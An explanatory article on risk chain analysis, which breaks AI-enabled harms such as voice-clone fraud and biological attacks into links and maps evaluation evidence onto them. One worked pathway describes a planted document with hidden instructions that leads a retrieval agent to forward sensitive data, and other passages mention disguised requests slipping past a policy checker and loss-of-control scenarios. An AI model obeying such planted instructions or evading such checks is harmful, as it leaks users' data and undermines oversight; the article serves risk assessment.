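# Risk chain analysis: breaking an AI-enabled harm into steps and placing evaluation evidence on each

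## What is a risk chain, and why place evaluations on one?

Risk chain analysis is a method for studying how an artificial intelligence (AI) system might contribute to a harm such as fraud or a cyberattack. An analyst lists the steps that must all happen before the harm occurs, looks for tests of AI systems relevant to each step, and marks the steps where evidence is limited or missing.

Risk chain analysis addresses a problem with interpreting the test scores that developers publish with their models. A score records what a model did under test conditions, but harm requires more than a capable model. Someone must want to cause the harm and be able to use the model, a victim must be within reach, and the defences must fail. Most harms also require materials or money. A score is evidence about one part of what harm requires, sometimes a small part, but readers easily mistake it for evidence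 about the whole.

An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, makes a related distinction between whether a model is capable of a task and whether it is useful to anyone. Evaluators can learn the first by examining the model's outputs alone, but to learn the second they have to study what people do with it. A chatbot may recite a laboratory protocol correctly and still give a malicious reader nothing that a search engine would not. The explainer cites a 2024 study of biological attack planning by RAND, an American research organisation, in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. Nobody in that study tried to carry out a plan. CSET therefore treats many such measurements as *proxies*, which test something easier to measure in place of what matters. The word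 *evaluation* covers all of these, from a set of exam questions to a trial with people.

### From hazard to harm

Risk analysts distinguish a *hazard*, which is something that may cause harm, from the *harm* itself, which is the loss somebody suffers. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, counts dangerous phenomena, substances, human activities and conditions among hazards. It shows risk as the overlap of hazard, exposure (who or what is in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). A flood does no damage where nobody has built, for example, because nothing is exposed. An AI system that can clone a voice is a hazard in this sense, but much has to happen before it leads to harm, such as somebody losing money from their account.

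A *risk chain* is an ordered set of steps, each of which must happen for a stated harm to occur. An impersonation fraud, for example, can be broken into six steps: (1) a fraudster picks a target and gathers her personal details; (2) he prepares a convincing message or a cloned voice; (3) the contact reaches her; (4) she believes it; (5) she sends money; (6) her bank neither stops the payment nor recovers it. Each step is a *link*, worded so that it either happens or does not, given the steps before it. The chain describes a particular *scenario*: who acts, with what resources, against whom, and with what outcome. Here, the scenario might be that one man, working alone with a laptop, rings a retired bank customer in her grandson's voice and asks for £3,000. If the fraudster were instead a gang that had bought stolen customer records, the six links would stay the same, but link 1 would be nearly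 done before the gang started, and link 6 would be more likely because the gang could move the money through several accounts within minutes.

Suppose a developer reports a very high score on a test of persuasive writing. The score bears directly on link 2. It may hint at something about link 4, although grading a persuasive essay is different from listening to a frightened relative on the telephone. It gives no evidence about link 6, because the wording of the message doesn't affect whether the bank holds a first payment to an unknown payee overnight. If the bank does hold such payments, and a clerk calls the customer the next morning, a much more persuasive model may barely change the number of victims. If the bank lets them through, the same model with the same score may matter a great deal.

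An analyst who records this for each link is starting an *evidence map*, a table that lists the links of a chain and the evaluations that inform each one. The persuasion test leaves the row for link 6 empty. If no other evaluation fills it, the row is a *coverage gap*. A row is also a coverage gap if its only evidence is indirect, outdated or unpublished. A gap is a lack of good evidence and doesn't imply danger. Banks may already stop nearly every payment of this kind, but an analyst can't tell from an empty row.

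*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. It matters at link 2 because fraudsters wrote convincing letters long before language models existed. A score for the model alone does not measure uplift. CSET separates two forms of it. A model may let a user finish a task more quickly or efficiently, which lowers the barrier to misuse, or it may let the user reach a more dangerous result, which raises the ceiling on harm.

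A *safeguard*, by contrast, makes a link less likely to succeed. It can be inside the AI system, as when a model declines to imitate a named person's voice, or outside it, like the bank's overnight hold. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, which uses the phrase "biological risk pathway" for much the same idea as a risk chain, recommends layering safeguards across several steps, against threats with or without AI. This can work because every link has to succeed for the harm to occur, so a defender only needs to stop one, and that defender doesn't have to be the model's developer.

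### Sandberg and Nelson's model

The risk chain that later writers on AI and biology adopted comes from biosecurity. In *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater danger of a deliberate biological attack comes from the many people with few resources or the handful with extensive resources.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) summarises the chain in *Who Should We Fear More* as a series of steps. An actor first forms an "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious" intention, which develops into a biological idea. The actor then converts the idea into data such as a genome, turns the data into something alive, cultures and tests it, and finally disperses it. The model in *Who Should We Fear More* is more abstract. An actor faces some number of steps, N, and a biological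 event follows only if the actor passes every one.

The remaining two assumptions concern an actor's power, which is roughly a matter of resources. The first is that the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail, and the chance climbs steeply with power until actors nearly always succeed. The second is that power follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power makes actors scarcer by the same factor. With an exponent of two, for instance, that factor is a hundred.

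The comparison then comes down to a short formula. Write p(x) for the chance that an actor of power x passes one step. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the actor's chance of passing all of them is p(x)^N. Write n(x) for the number of actors at that level of power. The number of successful attacks to expect from them, if each tries once, is

n(x) × p(x)^N.

The first factor gives more weight to less capable actors because there are so many of them, while the second gives more weight to more capable actors. The effect of the second factor grows with the number of steps.

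Suppose, for example, that 10,000 weak actors each pass any given step 10% of the time and ten strong actors each pass it 90% of the time. If the chain has six steps, the weak actors can expect 0.01 successes in total and the strong ones about 5.3. If the chain has only two steps and their skill is unchanged, the weak actors can expect 100 successes and the strong ones about 8.

*Who Should We Fear More* reports this pattern. In its model, the expected perpetrator of an attack is highly powered, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on actors. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that biosecurity planners should consider the power of actors and make sure that the steps are hard enough and not easy to bypass.

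Improving the odds at the hardest step can raise the chance of completing the whole chain more than making every other step certain, and much of the later argument about AI depends on this. If an actor has a 90% chance at each of five steps and a 1% chance at the sixth, the chance of completing all six is about 0.6%. Making the five easy steps certain raises it to 1%. Doubling the chance at the hard step to 2%, with the others unchanged, raises it to about 1.2%. A step like the sixth, which stops most attempts, is called a *bottleneck*.

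The model's conclusions are conditional on an attack happening, so they identify the likely perpetrator but not how likely an attack is. They also depend on assumed S-shaped curves. That shape is plausible for laboratory work, where money and training help. It is much less plausible for the first stage, if that counts as a step, because a larger budget does not make a person more likely to want an epidemic.

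Treating the links as independent is a further simplification. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, insists that analysts assess the dependencies among the events that can lead to a failure, as well as the uncertainty of each factor. In the fraud, for example, a customer who fully believes the voice on the telephone is also more likely to dismiss her bank's warning. This is one reason to word each link as conditional on the links before it.

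In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for agents capable of global damage, finding out how an engineered organism would spread outside the laboratory is far harder than any other step. He estimates that it is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He bases these figures on an argument about the complexity of ecosystems, not measurements. If he is even roughly right, a calculation that treats every step as equally hard is a poor guide to these agents, and the hardest-step result is the one to use.

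### Adding AI to the chain

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) adapted Sandberg and Nelson's chain, which they had used to study people, by pairing each scenario with a second version in which the actor also has an AI tool. AI increases the risk if it raises the probability of success or the severity of the consequences without lowering the other by more. The paper's illustrative ratings for the chance of success are high at the first three stages, low for making the organism and for testing it, and medium for dispersal. On those ratings, AI help with the later stages deserves more study than help with the early ones. The ratings are expert guesses because the data needed to measure the probabilities were not available.

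An AI tool could improve an actor's chances at a step or make the step unnecessary. According to the 2024 paper, AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step, though analysts have to reassess this as models improve. With the invented numbers, making one of the six steps certain for the 10,000 weak actors, which has the same effect as removing it, would raise their expected successes from 0.01 to 0.1, still far below the strong actors' 5.3. Raising their chances from 10% to 30% at every step would instead give about 7.3 expected successes, more than the strong actors. An evaluation that covers a single step could not distinguish a tool that helps only at that step from one that helps at every step, although expected successes in these two cases differ by a factor of more than seventy.

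Peppin and colleagues made a similar complaint after reviewing the published studies. Most work on language models and biological risk had tested access to information and planning, which is an early stage of the chain, and they knew of no empirical study connecting that access to the later stages. They recommended "whole-chain risk analysis" instead of focusing only on models' biological capabilities. Their other main finding, that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, was soon out of date. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the review had cited an OpenAI exercise and that by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment. The complaint about coverage does not depend on that finding, and if anything the reversal supports it, because evidence that was sound for one generation of models may not cover the next.

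### Related methods and the three outputs

Other fields began breaking failures into parts much earlier. Reliability engineers divide a system into components and subsystems, count its operators and users as part of it, and often draw the ways it can fail as fault trees or event trees, according to TU Delft's *Steps in a Risk Analysis*. Cyber defenders speak of an intrusion "kill chain", and *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* breaks down an attack's probability of success by step, using steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020) uses "risk chain" to mean the connections among risk factors in an AI system, its provider and its users, including connections that lead to accidents.

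Applied to AI evaluations, the method produces a chain with its scenario stated, an evidence map, and a list of coverage gaps. For each gap, the list gives a suitable kind of test and names an organisation that could run it. In the fraud example, an AI developer can study link 2 in-house. Link 6 needs payment records that only banks hold, so the list would assign it to a bank or to a regulator with the power to ask for them.

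*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) defends publishing uncertain estimates on the ground that experts can then pinpoint where they disagree. A risk chain does some of this even before anyone adds numbers. For example, two people who disagree about whether voice cloning is dangerous may find that they agree about links 1 to 5 and differ only because they are thinking of different banks.

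No standards body appears to have defined the method. Matsumoto and Ema published their model as a policy recommendation, and other authors use "threat model" or "risk pathway" to mean roughly the same thing. Two analysts may therefore divide the same harm into different steps. If one treats "she believes it" and "she sends money" as separate links and the other merges them, the merged link can hide a gap that is obvious in the first chain.

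## How is a harm broken into links?

An analyst builds a risk chain by listing steps backwards from the harm and forwards from the AI system, then reconciling the two lists. Most of the procedure comes from reliability engineering. It requires analysts to write down the choices that lead different analysts to different links.

### Building the fraud chain

The analyst starts by specifying the scenario. According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a well-formed scenario includes the hazard that starts the events, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order (including people's actions), the points where existing defences may work or fail, and the final harm. In the fraud, the hazard is the voice-cloning tool, and the conditions include the customer's savings and a grandson whose voice is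 on the internet. These details affect the links. For example, if the grandson has never posted a video, the fraudster has no voice to clone and must write to the customer instead.

The end state needs the same care. The harm is that £3,000 has left the customer's account and nobody has returned it, not just that she was deceived or that she paid. This wording brings the bank into the chain. An analyst who stopped at "the customer pays" would have only five links and could overlook the bank's role.

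The analyst works backwards from the end state, asking at each step what must have been true just before. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes this as a search for the events that are necessary and sufficient to produce the undesired one. For the money to be permanently lost, for example, the customer must have sent it and the bank must have failed to stop or recover it. Each event is necessary, and together they are sufficient. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes a simple group version, the fishbone method, in which participants keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers are no longer useful.

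The analyst also works forwards from the AI system, asking what somebody could do with it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using both directions, partly because each exposes omissions in the other. Working forwards on the fraud, the analyst might list three links: the tool clones the grandson's voice, the voice deceives the customer, and the customer sends money. Working backwards, the analyst finds a missing link, because the customer can't hear the voice unless her telephone company lets the call through and she picks up. The analyst missed this step when working forwards because it has nothing to do with AI. It becomes link 3, where a telephone company could stop the fraud without knowing anything about voice cloning.

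Merging the two lists can also split one event into two links. For example, "the voice deceives the customer" from the forward pass and "the customer believes that her grandson is calling" from the backward pass describe the same event. The second can't fail once the first has happened, so if both stay in, anyone who later puts probabilities on the links may count the same doubt twice. A quick check is whether the earlier link could happen and the later one still fail. "She believes the caller" and "she sends the money" pass this check, because a customer who fully believes the caller may have no savings, or may ring the grandson's mother before she pays.

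The analyst then words each link as a condition that assumes the earlier links have happened. Link 4 becomes "given that this call has reached her, she believes that her grandson is calling", which is narrower than "older people believe cloned voices". The narrower wording helps the analyst judge whether a proposed test fits the link. For example, volunteers asked to pick out fake recordings are on their guard, but a woman answering her phone at home probably isn't.

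A numbered list doesn't show all of the structure, so the analyst also marks joint requirements, alternatives and loops. The six links are joint requirements (AND), since all of them must succeed for the harm to occur. A link may also contain alternatives (OR). For example, the fraudster can find family details on social media or buy them in a stolen file. If the customer hangs up and the fraudster rings back with a better story, the chain loops from link 4 to link 2. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about phishing, where an attacker's first hundred failures inform the next attempt. A chain drawn for one call will therefore understate what a persistent caller can do.

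Links could be split indefinitely. A workable rule is to stop when somebody could test the link as it stands, or when one party could be responsible for it. Link 2 contains several tasks (finding a recording, cloning the voice, writing a script), but a developer could test them together. Link 6 covers both stopping the payment and recovering it, which is fine while the customer's own bank is responsible for both. If recovery depended mainly on the recipient's bank, the analyst would have a good reason to split the link.

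| Link | Worded as a condition | Alternatives, joint requirements and loops | Why the splitting stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraudster picks a target and gathers her personal details | Social media OR stolen records | Researchers can test what a searcher finds about consenting volunteers |
| 2 | Given the details, he prepares a convincing message or cloned voice | Message OR voice; a voice needs a recording AND a tool that accepts it | A developer can test its own tool |
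| 3 | Given the message or voice, the contact reaches her | For a call: it gets past any blocking AND she answers | The telephone company knows which calls it blocks |
| 4 | Given the contact, she believes it | Loop: if she doubts it, he can return to link 2 | Researchers can test belief with volunteers |
| 5 | Given her belief, she sends the money | She has the money AND nobody talks her out of it | Interviewers can ask people who believed such calls whether they paid |
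| 6 | Given the payment, her bank neither stops nor recovers it | Not stopped AND not recovered | The bank holds the records |

### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A plain chain shows a single route to the harm, but engineers have long used diagrams, such as fault trees, that show several. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote the original guide to fault trees, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA later updated it for aerospace.

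An analyst draws a *fault tree* by putting the undesired event at the top and its causes underneath, joined by AND and OR gates. The fraud has an AND gate at the top with six branches, and links 1 and 2 each have an OR gate below them. The tree's *minimal cut sets* are the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event. The fraudster has two ways to get the details and two ways to make the approach, so this tree has four minimal cut sets, each of which is a plain chain when its events are put in order. A safeguard that made voice cloning impossible would remove two of the four, because the fraudster could still send a written message, while a bank that stopped every such payment would remove them all.

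An analyst can also turn the tree into its logical complement, which NASA's handbook calls a success tree. This swaps the ANDs and ORs, so link 2 fails only if the fraudster can produce neither a convincing message nor a convincing voice.

Drawing the gates also exposes vague reasoning, because the analyst has to choose how the causes combine. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree in which an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises an election. They list the causes on one line: convincing synthetic media AND overseers who fail to detect it, OR AI-driven targeting of persuadable voters, OR recommendation algorithms that amplify the content. This is ambiguous, and on one reading amplification alone destabilises the election, which can't be what they mean.

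An *event tree* works forwards from an initiating event, branching at a series of yes-or-no questions, usually about whether a defence works. Touzet and colleagues' example starts when a model that can create convincing phishing schemes is released without sufficient safeguards. The questions are whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

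For the fraud, the tree could start when the call reaches the customer, then branch on whether she believes it, whether she pays, whether the bank stops the payment and, if not, whether the bank gets the money back. This gives five endings, and the plain chain includes only the worst. In another, the bank returns the money after a month. That isn't the stated harm, but the customer has still gone a month without the money, and the analyst may decide that the end state was too narrow.

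Engineers often combine the two trees, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each defence in it. The fault tree for "The bank fails to stop the payment" could have two branches: fraud detection raises no alert, OR it raises an alert AND a clerk releases the payment anyway. Better fraud detection would make the first failure less likely but do little to prevent the second.

A *bow-tie* puts an undesired event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst places preventive safeguards between the causes and the event, and reactive ones between the event and its consequences. With "she sends the money" in the middle, call blocking and a family password go on the left, and the overnight hold and the recovery procedure go on the right. Koessler and Schuett suggest an AI example in which the event is users getting around the usage limits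 on a developer's model. The causes include opening several accounts and stealing other people's access keys. Stronger authentication goes on the left, and automated alerts and account suspensions go on the right.

More detailed bow-ties also show what could make each safeguard fail. This helps attackers as well as defenders, and Koessler and Schuett warn that companies would need to protect some of these diagrams closely. They consider fault trees and event trees too simple, on their own, to give much insight into catastrophic AI risks, because both reduce causes to events that either happen or don't and arrange them in straight lines.

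### Two published sets of pathways

The two main attempts to draw such pathways for AI in general both appeared in 2025 and differ in what they count as a step. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents. Their pathways begin with an "aspect" of the AI system, which may be a capability, an area of knowledge or something in its surroundings that lets it act, such as internet access. The pathways end in an area of life where people or the natural world suffer harm.

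Six elements make up each pathway. The worked example concerns an AI agent that looks up documents before it answers:

1. The source aspect is the agent's ability to take outside documents into its knowledge base.
2. The hazard next to it is that an attacker can plant a document containing misleading data or hidden instructions.
3. In the intermediate step, the system processes the document and stores it.
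4. The "propagation operator" is the mechanism that carries the problem onward. Here, the agent recalls the planted text during a routine query and acts on it.
5. The final hazard is that the agent forwards sensitive data to an outsider.
6. The terminal aspect, where the harm falls, is individuals' privacy and security.

The first element is a property of the system and the last is an area of life. Neither is an event, so a risk chain made from this pathway would have four links. No step covers whether anyone checks incoming documents or blocks outgoing data, though Touzet and colleagues want every scenario to include these defences.

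Propagation operators are more useful for harms that spread through society. In biased medical diagnosis, for example, small harms accumulate as more patients pass through the system, and they spread when other healthcare providers adopt similar models. An analyst can generate a new pathway by applying a different operator to an existing one. Wisakanto and colleagues expect analysts to rely mostly on structured expert judgement for these later steps, because measurements are rarely available. They deliberately chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

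Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, borrows the idea of pathway modelling from that framework and applies it to six risks. For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one scenario. Chin also considers where safeguards could go, whether upstream (near the development of the AI system) or downstream (nearer the harm).

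| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where safeguards could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Model with relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death | Upstream, to limit capabilities; downstream, to make a pandemic less likely or less severe |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive capabilities | Cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations | Upstream, on capabilities; downstream, on defences and limiting damage |
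| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction | Mainly upstream, by halting development in time |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy | Mainly downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs |
| Environmental harm | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | Upstream, on efficiency; downstream, on clean energy and carbon removal |
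| Geopolitical conflict | Destabilised relations between states | Could be any event | International conflict and war | Mainly in relations between states |

An analyst can fill in the same three boxes for all six risks, but some of the risks suit a chain better than others. The weapons and cyber rows convert easily, because somebody has to carry out a series of actions and any of them might fail. The flowchart for sudden loss of control is based on a scenario from a work of fiction, and Chin accepts that some readers may find it unrealistic. The environmental row has no single event, since emissions build up continuously. In the geopolitical row the event could be almost anything, so the link would be "something triggers a conflict", which nobody could test.

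### How the actor and the country change the links

Chin lists using one scenario per risk as a limitation. The limitation is substantial because a different actor or place can add links, remove them, or make them easier or harder.

The links in a chain depend on who or what carries out the harm. Chin uses the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, as a historical comparison for biological misuse. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store the spores. A chain for that person would not need links for obtaining a laboratory or learning the techniques. For an amateur, those links might matter most, and any help from AI would have to show up there. In cyber offence, Chin notes that AI agents could in theory conduct an attack without human involvement. The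 chain would then need a link for how the agent came to attack that target, instead of one for how a criminal learns to use the model.

The country matters for similar reasons. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that the same hazard can follow different pathways where vulnerability and exposure differ. They compare this to the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955 and used largely the same strategy everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where public health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication.

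The links in a chain depend on where the AI tool is used, as an example from healthcare shows. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million initiative to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Suppose one of these tools recommends the wrong treatment. A chain drawn for a large, well-staffed hospital might include the link "a second clinician fails to notice the mistake". Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. A clinic with one nurse has no second clinician, so that link disappears and one fewer thing has to go wrong before the patient is harmed. Only 40% of health facilities in the region have reliable electricity, which may add links, for example if the power fails while staff are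 trying to treat the patient's reaction. These figures show that the chain would differ from the hospital's, but not how often the tools will be wrong.

The end state can also depend on the country. Ireri and colleagues compare a $200 billion loss in Kenya, about 150% of a year's economic output, with the same loss in the United Kingdom, about 6%. The United Kingdom could probably borrow and recover, while Kenya would face an existential crisis. Ireri and colleagues therefore set their economic threshold for critical harm at 5% of a country's output instead of a fixed sum.

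The fraud chain depends just as much on location. If the customer lived somewhere that people mostly send money through their mobile operator, a telephone company would be responsible for link 6. The same company might also be responsible for link 3, so a single failure at the company could affect both links.

### The objection that accidents are not sequences

This kind of dependence underlies a deeper objection to risk chains. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex, tightly coupled systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when each component seems to be working as intended. Chin uses Perrow's theory to distinguish linear from non-linear pathways, and classifies gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear.

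Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices fell, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion, and recovered in less than half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order, followed by selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. An analyst could write this as a sequence after the event, but it would be a strange risk chain because large orders and automated selling are ordinary, and the damage came from how the algorithms responded to one another.

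Safety engineers developed *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for problems like this. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops instead of listing steps towards a harm. In each loop, a controller (a person or a machine) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. In the procedure Koessler and Schuett set out, the analyst names the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. Next, the analyst asks whether each control action could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too long or too short. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things.

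In their aviation example, the automatic brakes fail to slow a landing aircraft and the crew do not brake by hand. One possible cause is that the wheel-speed signal briefly reads zero while the anti-skid system is working, which gives the controllers false information about the wheels. Touzet and colleagues apply the method to the release of a language model. In their example, an automated policy checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late.

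The bank's overnight hold can fail in much the same way. Suppose the fraudster tells the customer to expect a call from her bank and to say that the payment is for a new boiler. The bank holds the payment and a clerk rings the customer, who confirms it, so the clerk releases it. The hold worked and the clerk followed the rules, but the feedback was false because the customer was still deceived. The plain chain reduces all of this to "her bank neither stops the payment nor recovers it".

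The usual reply is that an analyst can add whatever is missing. Link 6 is conditional on link 4, so its wording can state that the customer still believes the story when the clerk rings. The analyst can write out a loop as a first call, a second call and so on. For tangled causes, Koessler and Schuett recommend *causal mapping*, in which a group writes down events, draws arrows between them and looks for feedback loops. For clusters of related pathways, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on other events.

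This reply works for the boiler story only if somebody has already thought of it. A second analysis by outside reviewers may find branches that the first one missed, but it too can include only the branches its reviewers think of. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that advanced AI makes the problem worse, because an AI system may find routes to failure that are in nobody's diagram. They compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

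STPA's inventors claim that it has identified more causes of accidents than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that this advantage is still contested and that STPA may find different causes rather than more of them. STPA is also slow to learn and has no standardised form. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with a bow-tie and use STPA to expand on complex issues.

For the fraud, that would mean keeping the six links and using STPA on the bank's hold. For an international race to build AI, it is hard to know where to begin. An organisation using STPA draws a boundary around the parts of the system it has some control over, and no single organisation controls much of a race between states.

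## How does an analyst decide which link an evaluation informs?

An evaluation informs a link if a different result would have changed the analyst's view of whether that link succeeds. To check this, the analyst writes out the inference from the result to the link. The inference from a persuasive-writing score to link 4 of the fraud might be "readers found the model's essays persuasive, so a customer who hears a script from the same model will believe that her grandson is calling." An analyst who has written this out is unlikely to treat the score as strong evidence for link 4.

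### Seven kinds of evaluation

Most evaluations fall into one of seven kinds, and each kind needs a different inference.

| Kind | What the evaluators do | Example for the fraud | Inference needed to reach the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Put fixed questions to a model and mark its answers | Questions about which appeals make people send money (link 2) | A model that answers well also writes messages that work |
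| Agent task | Give a model tools and a goal, and let it work alone | A model searches a mock social network for a family's details (link 1) | Real sites hold similar details and don't block the search |
| End-to-end test | Require several consecutive links in one run | A model researches a consenting volunteer, writes a script and calls him (links 1 to 3) | The customer is as easy to research and to reach as the volunteer |
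| Controlled trial with people | Compare people who have an AI system with people who don't | Volunteers write appeals from an invented relative, with or without a chatbot (link 2) | Volunteers work as hard and as well as fraudsters |
| Adversarial test of safeguards | Try to make a system do what its developer forbids | Testers ask a voice tool to clone a stranger's voice (link 2) | Fraudsters have the testers' skill and patience, and no easier tool |
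| Monitoring of real use | Examine logs for signs of misuse | A voice-cloning company reviews the accounts it closed for impersonation (link 2) | The misuse it caught resembles the misuse it missed |
| Incident records | Collect reports of harm that has happened | A bank counts the reported frauds in which it recovered the money (link 6) | Victims who report the fraud are typical of victims |

Question sets are easy to repeat, so evaluators can compare many models on the same one. But a model's score can rise without the model becoming more useful to a fraudster. CSET warns that developers may optimise a model for a well-known set, and that a model may have been exposed to the questions before the test. An agent task is harder to pass from memory, but a mock social network contains only what its designers put there.

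An end-to-end test can reveal failures that separate tests miss, because mistakes carry over from one link to the next. A model might pick the wrong grandson at link 1 and then write an excellent script about him, which would pass a test of link 2 alone but fail when used in the call. Evaluators need to record how far each run got, because if they report only that nine runs in ten failed, the analyst can't tell where the runs failed. Evaluators run tests of this kind in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into.

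Adversarial testing of safeguards, or *red-teaming*, usually stops too early to inform the later links. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could have done anything with it. Reports on these exercises also rarely include what the same testers could have achieved with a search engine.

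Monitoring and incident records come from real fraud, but they leave out many attempts, because a customer who hangs up on the caller has no reason to ring her bank. A bank's records can therefore be direct evidence for link 6, where every case has already reached the bank, but nearly useless for link 4, where the analyst also needs to know about customers who didn't believe the caller.

### What to record in each cell

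Two evaluations of the same kind can differ in almost everything that matters to a link, so each cell of the evidence map needs a short code. A 2025 study of cloned voices by Barrington and colleagues makes a good example. As *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes it, the researchers made clones with a commercial system, and participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, participants were right only about 60% of the time. The clones came from more than 200 speakers, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). An analyst could code the study for link 4 like this:

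| Field | Options | Entry for the cloned-voice study |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Direct, proxy or no evidence | Proxy |
| Model and date | Name or type of system, and year | Commercial voice-cloning system, 2025 |
| Skill of the people tested | Novice, trained, expert | Listeners with no technical aids |
| Comparison | What the result is better or worse than | Real recordings of the same speakers |
| Safeguards | On, off or not tested | Not tested |
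| Publication | Published, partly published or withheld | Published |

Fit requires the most judgement. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial in one group of patients is the only evidence about another, and they often rate their evidence with the GRADE scheme. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison*, a review of behavioural research, used GRADE to judge how indirect its evidence was for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. An analyst can judge the evidence for a link on the same four points. In the cloned-voice study, the population was people who had agreed to judge voices, while the target in the scenario is a retired woman answering her telephone. The intervention, a cloned voice, is a reasonable match. The comparator, the real voice, is suitable for measuring how much worse a clone is. The outcome is the weakest match, because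 a listener can judge that two voices belong to one person without believing that he is on the line and in trouble. An analyst who codes evidence as direct should be able to defend the match on all four points.

The analyst uses the date to decide when to look again, since a 2025 result may understate what a newer tool can do. Skill matters most at links where the user does the work. A sound engineer's flawless voice clone is weak evidence that an untrained fraudster could make one. The safeguards entry also depends on the scenario. A test with safeguards on measures what a paying customer can get from the developer's product, but if the fraudster runs a freely downloadable model at home, a test with safeguards off is a better guide.

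The publication field shows how far anyone else can check the cell. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers issued with a model's release and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers could report authoritatively on matters such as where their data came from. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. The study covered social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use, so it is only suggestive about fraud, but it shows why an analyst can't expect outside researchers to fill every row.

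### Why uplift needs a control group

The comparison field matters most when an analyst wants to know what AI has changed. Suppose volunteers write 100 appeals for money with a chatbot's help, and raters find 60 of them convincing. That result alone doesn't show any uplift. The chatbot has barely helped if volunteers without it write 55 convincing appeals out of 100, but if they write only 12, it has increased the number fivefold.

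Vaccaro and colleagues make this comparison the basis of their framework for "harmful capability uplift". Their measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone.

In the two cases above, U is about 1.1 and 5. The people working alone must still have search engines and other ordinary tools, because a fraudster would.

The framework also requires a third condition, in which the AI system does the task alone. The denominator of a second ratio is the result of the AI system alone or of people alone, whichever is better. Suppose raters are also convinced by 60 of the 100 appeals that the chatbot wrote alone. The second ratio is then 60 ÷ 60, or 1, which means the volunteers added nothing. The fraudster's writing ability would no longer matter at link 2 of the fraud chain.

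Control groups are becoming harder to keep separate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. Participants who know one another may also share what they learned. Such contamination tends to improve the control group's results, so the trial will usually understate uplift.

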